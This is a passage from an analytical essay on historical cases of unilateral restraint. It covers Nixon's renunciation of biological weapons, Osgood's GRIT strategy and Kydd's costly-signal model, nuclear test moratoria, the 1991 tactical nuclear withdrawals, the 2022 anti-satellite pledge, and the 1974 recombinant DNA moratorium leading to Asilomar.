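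There is much better evidence that protest mattered. In 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. The government also faced criticism for dumping chemical weapons at sea, for storing them on Okinawa and in Germany, and for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Congress added pressure with a law that restricted the testing, transport and procurement of chemical and biological weapons (Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, 1970). It was approved on 19 November 1969, six days before Nixon's announcement.

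Officials discussed the politics openly. Laird complained that the study lacked a plan for handling Congress and the public, and Nixon asked for a positive statement that would show "the right leadership". Wampler, citing the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, reports that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved the same thing. But most of the protesters' specific complaints concerned chemical weapons, tear gas and herbicides, which Nixon largely kept. The protest gave him a reason to make a concession, and biological weapons were the easiest to give up because they had little military value. Tucker suggests that the gesture also helped protect the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which fits Laird's argument for treating chemical and biological weapons separately.

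### What the United States kept

Nixon's decisions left several means of retaliation and defence in place.

| Area | Given up | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | All use, stocks and offensive production | Defensive research |
| Toxins, from February 1970 | Use, stocks and production for military operations | Defensive research |
| Lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons | First use | Stocks and the right to retaliate |
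| Tear gas and herbicides | Nothing | Use in war |

The chemical arsenal was the most important hedge. It contained roughly 30,000 tons of agent, although about 13,000 of those were mustard gas, which Laird wanted to destroy. A country with only conventional and nuclear forces might have to choose between an inadequate response and a dangerous one. DuBridge told Nixon that he would rather answer a biological attack with chemical weapons than with nuclear ones. Keeping the chemical stocks therefore reduced what the country lost by giving up biological weapons. It also made the decision easier for the chiefs to accept, because they cared more about chemical weapons.

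Defensive research was a more limited hedge. Scientists could continue to develop vaccines, watch for technical surprises and retain some of the knowledge needed to start again. Without Pine Bluff, however, the United States could no longer resume production in a month. In the ledger, R fell but did not reach zero. Nixon assured the public that intelligence agencies would continue to watch other countries' programmes. The first annual review of his policy, which officials sent him in February 1971, found that intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes was inadequate.

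Later accounts sometimes exaggerate how much the United States gave up. The Nixon Foundation claims that Nixon ended all biological research, and Wampler writes that he also ended the offensive chemical programme. Both claims contradict the National Security Council memorandum, which preserved a chemical force for retaliation and allowed research into the offensive properties of biological agents where this was necessary for defence.

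The exception for defensive research made the restraint harder for outsiders to interpret, because a laboratory studying how an agent might penetrate a defence can look much like one designing a weapon. American officials were also unsure what it allowed. In July 1970 Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff reported confusion over whether the new policy required secret biological research at all, and the 1971 review recommended a committee to define the permitted work more precisely. According to Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist whom Mauroni cites, the Soviet Union assumed that the American programme had continued in secret.

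### Whether the weapons were worth anything

The Pacific trials are the best evidence that the weapons Nixon gave up had value. If they had been worthless, as a sceptic might argue, his decision would not count against race logic. After more than two decades of work, the army had agents, delivery systems and a plant that could begin production in a month. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Nixon expected the armed services committees in Congress to oppose his decision.

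Military resistance was limited, though. Wheeler conceded that biological weapons mattered less to the chiefs than chemical ones. The National Security Council staff thought a full capability would require a larger programme than the existing one, and found no clear military use for lethal biological weapons. These judgements predate the announcement, so at least some officials doubted the weapon's value before the United States renounced it.

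The two bodies of evidence are consistent if destructive power is distinguished from military value. Biological weapons could have killed many people, but a state with thousands of nuclear weapons gained little from another way to do so. For a state without nuclear weapons, they might have been much more valuable. Nixon therefore gave up a small military advantage and an inexpensive form of insurance. His decision is a counterexample to the claim that a state can never safely stop while a rival continues, but it does not show that a state will give up a weapon it expects to be decisive.

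Nixon decided policy on chemical and biological weapons on the same day and with the same rival in mind, but for chemical weapons he promised only not to use them first. His advisers believed that having chemical weapons deterred others from using them, and they knew that the Soviet Union had a large stockpile.

### The path to the 1972 Convention

In August 1969, before Nixon acted, Britain presented a draft treaty in Geneva that covered biological weapons but not chemical ones. Soviet proposals at the United Nations that autumn covered both. The United States could support the British draft without major changes only if it limited its own programme to defensive research. Nixon chose that policy, and in his November announcement he endorsed the draft's principles without accepting its exact terms.

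Verification was the main difficulty. The British draft provided for United Nations investigations of suspected violations, but not for on-site inspection. Philip Farley, deputy director of the American arms control agency, told Nixon that an inspection scheme would be hard to devise. Some officials feared that supporting the draft would weaken American opposition to unverifiable provisions in other agreements. Kissinger recommended supporting the draft in principle while these questions remained open, and Nixon promised to seek safeguards.

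The United States and more than 100 other countries signed the resulting Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, but it had no system for verifying compliance. Tucker says Nixon's renunciation led to its rapid negotiation. Since the British draft came first, the American decision is better understood as clearing the way for an existing proposal.

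The earlier decision also helps explain why the United States could accept a treaty without verification. It had already decided to live without biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same, so undetected cheating would leave it in the position it had already chosen. By joining, the United States gave up its legal freedom to resume its program, but it could hope that other countries would make the same commitment. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly broke it. The treaty still lacked verification after the Cold War. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, because it doubted that inspectors could verify compliance and feared that inspections would expose defensive research and business secrets.

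## Restraint announced in the hope that a rival will match it

Most of Nixon's advisers thought that renouncing biological weapons in 1969 made sense whether or not the Soviet Union followed. Other leaders have shown restraint mainly in the hope that a rival would match it. In the ledger's terms, they relied on p, the chance that the rival matches the restraint, and on M, the value of that match. Governments have tried this with nuclear tests, short-range nuclear weapons and anti-satellite missiles, and rivals matched some of these steps but not others.

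### How a first step is meant to work

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known plan for such steps in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). In an arms race, each side takes unilateral steps in answer to the other's. Osgood thought that conciliatory steps could follow the same pattern, and he called his strategy graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of his rules, which in substance are:

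- The risk of each step should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated.
- Steps should vary in kind and place, and include cultural, scientific and economic measures as well as disarmament.
- The opponent should be unable to predict a step before its announcement.
- The government must sincerely intend to reduce tension.
- It should announce each step before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the opponent to reciprocate in some form.
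- It should continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

Announcing a step in advance tells the rival what to look for, and continuing it gives a suspicious rival time to check that it is real. Osgood did not want a government to take ever greater risks during that time, so under the first rule it can take bigger steps only after the rival responds.

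Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country secure, yet large and clear enough to convince the rival of a real change. If the rival does nothing, the government can reverse the step with little harm. This matters because states have no court to turn to if a rival takes advantage of them. In 1980 Osgood published a list of ten criteria that, according to the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood, put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first if the other defects.

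In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) argued that rivals can restrain themselves without trusting each other, as long as each expects the other to resume if it does. He imagined one side proposing restraint through its actions and continuing only as long as the other side matched it. Because nobody writes down the terms, both sides must be able to recognise the limit from conduct alone, as they can with "no nuclear tests". If each side chose its own mix of permitted explosive yields, altitudes and places, the two would be unlikely to settle on the same limits, and ambiguous tests could gradually weaken the restraint.

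### Why a costly step carries information

A rival may suspect that a conciliatory step is a trick. It learns almost nothing from the step if an aggressor could take it with little to lose. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A step that reveals this difference, because an aggressor would be unwilling to imitate it, is called a costly signal.

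*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains Kydd's model using two types of state. A benign state has stag hunt preferences, and a hostile state has prisoner's dilemma preferences. Each state knows its own type but not the other's.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
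| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

The states play two rounds. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α, the size of the first step relative to what is at stake in the second. Each state then sees what the other did and chooses again.

Suppose α is 1 and each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. Suppose also that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not. A benign state that cooperates has a one-in-three chance of getting 2 now and 2 later, and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, so its expected payoff is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. If it defects, it gets 1 from a benign rival now and nothing later, for an expected payoff of 1/3. It therefore cooperates.

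A hostile state could pretend to be benign by cooperating in the first round. Against a benign rival, it would get 1 now and 2 later by betraying the rival's trust. Against a hostile one, it would lose 1. With a 1/3 chance that the rival is benign, pretending is worth 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 on average, while trying to exploit the rival immediately is worth 2/3. A hostile state therefore does not pretend, so a state that cooperates in the first round shows that it is benign.

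The result depends on the size of the step, α. If α is 0.2, a hostile state gets 0.6 from pretending to be benign and only 0.13 from exploiting its rival immediately, so hostile states would cooperate too and the signal would lose its value. If α is 3, a benign state gets 0.67 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it does not take the first step. With these payoffs, when trust t (the chance that the rival is benign) is below one half, the signal is fully convincing only if α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range shrinks from 0.67–2 when t is one third to 0.20–0.25 when t is one tenth, so very suspicious states must begin with a small step and have little room for error.

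Small steps also have a weakness. Bidgood reports that the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler objected to GRIT because nothing in it ensures that a rival that behaves well on minor issues will still do so when the stakes and the temptation are greater. In the model, when α is 0.2, a hostile state behaves well while the stakes are low but not once they are high.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and almost 85% at the highest, so a cooperative signal was more informative when the stakes were higher. But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. When trust was low, benign pairs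 failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for small sums are a limited guide to how governments behave, but the experiment gave the theory favourable conditions, and distrust still reduced cooperation more than the model predicts.

### The nuclear test halt of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. Fear of radioactive fallout grew, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its tests. This put political pressure on the United States, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to improve the country's image, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon believed that testing kept the United States ahead.

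Eisenhower first agreed to a conference of experts on how to detect tests. The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Unlike the Soviet announcement in March, his offer was conditional. All three countries held more tests in September and October before the halt took effect.

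The testing halt continued after the year ended, although Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. Schelling considered it arms control, even without a signed document, because each side would probably resume if the other did. He acknowledged that nobody could be sure about the tests easiest to disguise. Meanwhile, talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections on Soviet territory.

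On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests that month but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. Together the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records an intelligence official's estimate that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring of 1961 and that its designers had worked vigorously since 1958. Design work had continued during the halt, and the side that planned to resume testing could prepare in secret.

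The United States responded by demanding more control. In October Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a return to an uncontrolled moratorium, according to the US State Department's *October 1961*, a list of documents from that month. Osgood, by contrast, was still recommending unilateral initiatives to a Harvard student group some six weeks after the Soviet resumption, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

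### Kennedy's announcement of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two sides also agreed to install a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

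Kennedy's offer was much narrower than the earlier halt because both sides could go on testing underground. It also avoided the dispute over inspections, since atmospheric tests could be detected from a distance and the new treaty needed no inspectors. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev had hinted at accepting two or three inspections a year, while American officials considered eight to ten sufficient and Kennedy was willing to accept five or six.

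The exchange of gestures slowed that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought it had worked too well. The Soviet Union began to offer initiatives, and the American government had to either answer them or let the new mood weaken. West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. Bunn argues that Etzioni missed further steps under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, when the two sides made reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in troops in Central Europe.

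The events of 1963 fit Osgood's pattern, but it is unclear whether Kennedy was deliberately using GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of the strategy until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, but this does not show that Kennedy read it.

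### Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev went further than Kennedy and halted all Soviet nuclear tests, including those underground. The moratorium began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Gorbachev initially said it would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but he extended the moratorium several times anyway, much as Osgood's last rule advises.

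The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium. The Reagan administration argued that it needed tests to modernise its arsenal and keep it reliable. It also said that the Soviet Union had completed an intensive series of tests just before stopping, and that nobody could adequately verify a ban. In 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists working with a private organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, place seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the objection about verification, but American policy did not change. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

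The Soviet test moratorium was a serious step by the standard of costly signals, because Soviet weapon designers went without tests for more than 18 months while their American counterparts continued. But convincing the American government of Gorbachev's sincerity would not necessarily have stopped it from testing, because it valued the results. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. The moratorium may have contributed to that trust, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's many other concessions.

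### The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own while challenging the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

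Bush acted without waiting for a Soviet reply, so the Soviet Union could see that the policy had already begun. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, a case study by Koch (2012), reports that by the end of the day after the announcement, the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years.

Gorbachev responded on 5 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to:

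- eliminate nuclear artillery shells, warheads for tactical missiles and nuclear mines;
- remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines, and put them in central storage with those of land-based naval aircraft;
- separate warheads from air-defence missiles, store them centrally and destroy some of them.

The American ground-launched weapons came to roughly 2,150 warheads, about 1,300 of them artillery shells and most of the rest for Lance missiles. The total American stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994. Koch describes this as the largest reduction in so short a time in American nuclear history, though the 1991 announcement was not its only cause. It would be hard for outsiders to confirm that Gorbachev had kept his promises, because estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from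 about 12,000 to almost 22,000 warheads and neither side gave the other a right to inspect.

Bush had some reason to expect the Soviets to match the step when he announced it. American officials had contacted Gorbachev shortly beforehand, and Koch cites his reaction as an example of a cautious but positive one. Gorbachev also approved a public statement in which Bush expressed optimism about the Soviet response.

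### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the ground to strike a satellite. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites in a test. Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing* reports that the test produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris and forced the International Space Station's crew to shelter. Such debris can stay in orbit for decades. A Chinese test in 2007 left over 3,500 trackable pieces, and the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later.

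Canada joined the pledge in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Australia followed. In August 2023 European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* (2023) reported commitments from all 27 members of the European Union, which brought the total to at least 34 states. Of these, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite in such a test. The other three states that had done so, Russia, China and India, were not among the 34.

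In December 2022, 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution against the tests. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Many supporters had not made the pledge themselves, and SpaceNews quoted a South Korean diplomat as saying that they needed time to review its domestic effects. The Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) found that governments disagreed about the resolution's narrow scope and whether a voluntary norm was preferable to a binding treaty.

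The United States gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the country had never stated an intention to field a dedicated weapon of this kind since the Cold War, although it had used a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a satellite in 2008. The pledge also allows tests against simulated targets in orbit. A hostile state with no plans for destructive tests could have made the same promise, so in Kydd's terms the pledge revealed little about American intentions. It could still make future tests more embarrassing for other states.

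### What separated the matched cases from the unmatched ones

| Step | Offer | Rival's response | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | No nuclear tests | The US stopped that autumn, on condition that others did too | Remote instruments, weaker for underground tests | Soviet resumption in 1961 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | No atmospheric tests while others abstained | Soviet agreement within weeks | Remote instruments | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
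| Gorbachev, 1985–87 | No nuclear tests | The US kept testing | Seismometers, some of them American from 1986 | Soviet resumption in 1987 |
| Bush, 1991 | Withdrawal of most tactical nuclear weapons | Similar Soviet promises in eight days | No inspections | Large cuts on the American side, Soviet cuts hard to confirm |
| United States, 2022 | No destructive anti-satellite missile tests | Russia and China declined | Debris that others can track | Pledges mainly from states without such weapons |

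In these cases, neither how much the first side gave up nor how easily its restraint could be checked predicts whether the rival matched it. Gorbachev gave up a lot with his moratorium, which went unmatched, while Kennedy's offer required fairly little and led to a treaty. Anyone with the right instruments can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, yet Russia and China declined to join. In 1991 the Soviet Union responded even though neither side could inspect the other's warheads.

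The rivals' responses fit better with what they would have lost by matching the restraint. In 1963 both sides could continue their weapons programmes underground. In 1991 both wanted to reduce the dangers of tactical weapons. In 1985, by contrast, the Reagan administration thought a halt would harm its own modernisation. In 2022 the United States asked Russia and China to give up tests of a weapon that may be worth more to them, because American forces rely so heavily on satellites.

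*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, supports this explanation. It examines three attempts at nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the test halt of 1958–61, which it classes as a success that later failed. It attributes the results to whether either side expected to gain on the other, whether leaders were willing to give up short-term benefits for long-term ones, and whether cheating seemed worth the risk. In 1955, for example, Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military establishments and allow flights over each other's territory. Khrushchev rejected the idea the same evening, even though cheating would have been easy to detect. CNA points out that American bases were already well known, so the Soviet Union would have given away more information than it received.

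Governments could reverse their restraint in both the matched and unmatched cases, which helps explain why they were willing to begin but not why rivals responded. The laboratories stayed open during the test halts, and the American Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 treaty only on conditions that included continued testing underground. In 1991 the United States implicitly kept the right to redeploy its naval weapons in a crisis. Sokov and Potter note in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that it kept some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles until they were judged redundant in a 2010 review.

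The easier a step is to reverse, the less it reassures anyone, because a hostile state could imitate it with less risk. Either side can also reverse its own steps later. By 1996 Russian officials were publicly discussing whether to reverse the 1991 commitments if NATO expanded. Governments can reduce this problem by destroying some weapons and storing others, as both sides promised to do in 1991, because destroyed weapons take longer to replace.

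### Whether the rival would have stopped anyway

In the cases where a rival matched the restraint, the first move may not have been the cause, because both sides may already have wanted to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union certainly shared interests in 1963. Kennedy feared that China would get nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would. In August 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that both their countries would be better off if no others developed them. Sokov and Potter found that the Soviet reasons for responding in 1991 closely matched the American ones. One of the most important concerns was control over tactical nuclear weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus.

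But *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because their leaders misread each other's motives, and that unilateral concessions can help overcome this distrust. The superpowers missed such an opportunity several times before 1963. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States suggested a ban that exempted underground tests, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford credit secret messages between the leaders, followed by Kennedy's speech, with breaking the deadlock.

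The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had already increased both sides' interest in a treaty, and the Soviet quarrel with China was growing worse. These changes might eventually have produced an agreement without the speech, but they less easily explain why it came within eight weeks of the speech.

Bush's first move had a clearer effect on the form of the Soviet response in 1991. The Soviet Union could have secured its weapons in the Caucasus by moving them to Russia, without promising to destroy its nuclear artillery shells or take weapons off its ships. Gorbachev publicly promised both eight days after Bush's speech, and his pledges covered many of the same types of weapon as Bush's.

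## Scientists who halted their own experiments

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had no authority over foreign laboratories, but according to the organisers, everyone complied until an international conference ended the halt seven months later. Conditions in the field made this easier than it would have been for rival states or companies, and other scientists' attempts at restraint went differently where those conditions were missing.

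### Berg's tumour-virus experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use viruses to carry foreign genes into animal cells. His laboratory worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined him in December 1970, planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. She would grow the plasmid in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) explains that Mertz hoped copying the viral genes this way would help show how they cause cancer.

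In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that SV40 made human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that bacteria carrying its genes might grow in people's intestines (Fredrickson's 1991 *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* reconstructs the call and what followed). According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg at first saw no reason for alarm because many laboratory workers had handled the virus without ill effects. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, and available data on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates. But after consulting other scientists, Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. That autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria.

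Accounts differ on what Berg gave up. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that he had not planned to put the hybrid into bacteria deliberately. Fredrickson and Yi both describe such a plan, and Yi draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz. Harvard's *SV40 Dimerization* adds that the hybrid Berg's group built could not have multiplied in *E. coli*, because the cut that opened the plasmid left it unable to copy itself. Berg may therefore have given up less than he thought, although he considered the experiment extremely important at the time.

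Before the 1974 letter, other laboratories were asking for plasmids to carry out the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he told Time. Their experiments threatened to undo the effect of his restraint.

Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), faced the same pressure. He held hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes and did not want to share them unless recipients agreed to take precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis supplied samples the next month. The NIH later made recipients sign a memorandum on precautions, but Fredrickson notes that several did not follow it.

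### The letter of July 1974

In 1972 a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it can join. At a conference in June 1973 Herbert Boyer, who ran the student's laboratory, described how he and Stanford's Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme to combine two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg recalled Norton Zinder saying there that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

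The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 covered new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
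- Type 2 covered joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other viral DNA that could copy itself.

The letter asked scientists to weigh carefully, rather than defer, a further group of experiments that joined DNA from animal cells to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. These raised concern because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. Other work could continue. Berg told the magazine Discover, for instance, that his group saw no harm in putting *E. coli* genes into *E. coli*.

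The signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon some worthwhile experiments.

### How well laboratories kept the halt

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, claim that everyone observed the moratorium. Maxine Singer had helped to organise the 1975 conference, so this is the organisers' assessment of their own work. The National Library of Medicine repeats the claim, as does Grace (2015) in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The letter did not provide for inspections, so the claim means only that no breach came to light.

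There is some direct evidence of compliance. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop Type 1 experiments he already had under way, and he distributed hundreds of copies. Opponents also argued openly against the halt, which they would have had less reason to do if they had intended to ignore the request. Ephraim Anderson, a British plasmid researcher, complained to *Nature* that the statement was pompous, and Watson, who had signed the letter, was calling for an end to the halt by February 1975.

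The National Library of Medicine judges that the halt slowed progress briefly and left much of the field's work untouched. Most laboratories lost only time, but Mertz never carried out the cloning experiment that had started the debate. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Cohen and Boyer to clone toad DNA in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the method, and Yi argues that Mertz's contribution went unrecognised.

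Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt. This broke no promise, because a patent application requires no new experiments. The filing kept R high in the ledger's terms, and it shows that a university could protect the commercial value of its earlier discoveries while its scientists waited.

### The Asilomar conference

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 American scientists attended, along with about 60 from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. Berg chose the final list. The organisers also admitted 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

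Three working groups proposed rules for different kinds of DNA, and specialists in each area suspected that outsiders would restrict their research. Anderson asked which members of one panel had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted that they had too little experience. When Watson called for an end to the moratorium, Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

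Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, offered a solution in a session he led on biological containment, which means using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Until then the participants had mostly discussed physical containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air. A group that worked on a virus called lambda stayed up late and had designed a safer version on paper by morning.

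On the third evening, lawyers explained how the scientists might be liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their research. The prospect of outside control made the scientists more determined to agree. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, which the conference approved the next day with four or five votes against. Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among the opponents. Cohen said he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

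In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they defined four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
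| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, where no special danger is likely | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, reduced air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

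Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products. The halt was lifted for all other experiments, subject to conditions. The participants also agreed to share improved bacteria and plasmids freely, so a laboratory that invented a safer host could not use it to shut out its rivals.

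### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a biological containment level and a physical one, which ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with air locks and protective clothing. For biological containment, EK1 meant using the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required strains altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 scientists had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

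The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money from laboratories that disobeyed its guidelines. This threat gave the guidelines a force that the 1974 letter had lacked. Other laboratories followed them voluntarily, according to Grace. The guidelines were also more burdensome than the seven-month halt, because scientists had to argue for new facilities and the rules did not loosen substantially until the end of 1978.

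By 1995, millions of recombinant DNA experiments had caused no documented harm to public health, Berg and Singer reported, and most such work was free of regulation. Nobody had this evidence in 1974, which weakens the criticism that the halt delayed useful research for nothing. Some of the evidence could come only from the experiments in question, and the rules allowed for this by becoming stricter or looser as knowledge grew.

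### Why the halt held

Few laboratories could do the work, and scientists from the leading ones had helped write the request. Cohen and Boyer, whose method had made the experiments easy, signed the letter that restricted them. Laboratories also relied on one another for enzymes, plasmids and viruses. The scientists most able to take over the halted work were therefore among those who had stopped, so little of it moved elsewhere. When Berg stopped alone in 1971, the others were still free to continue.

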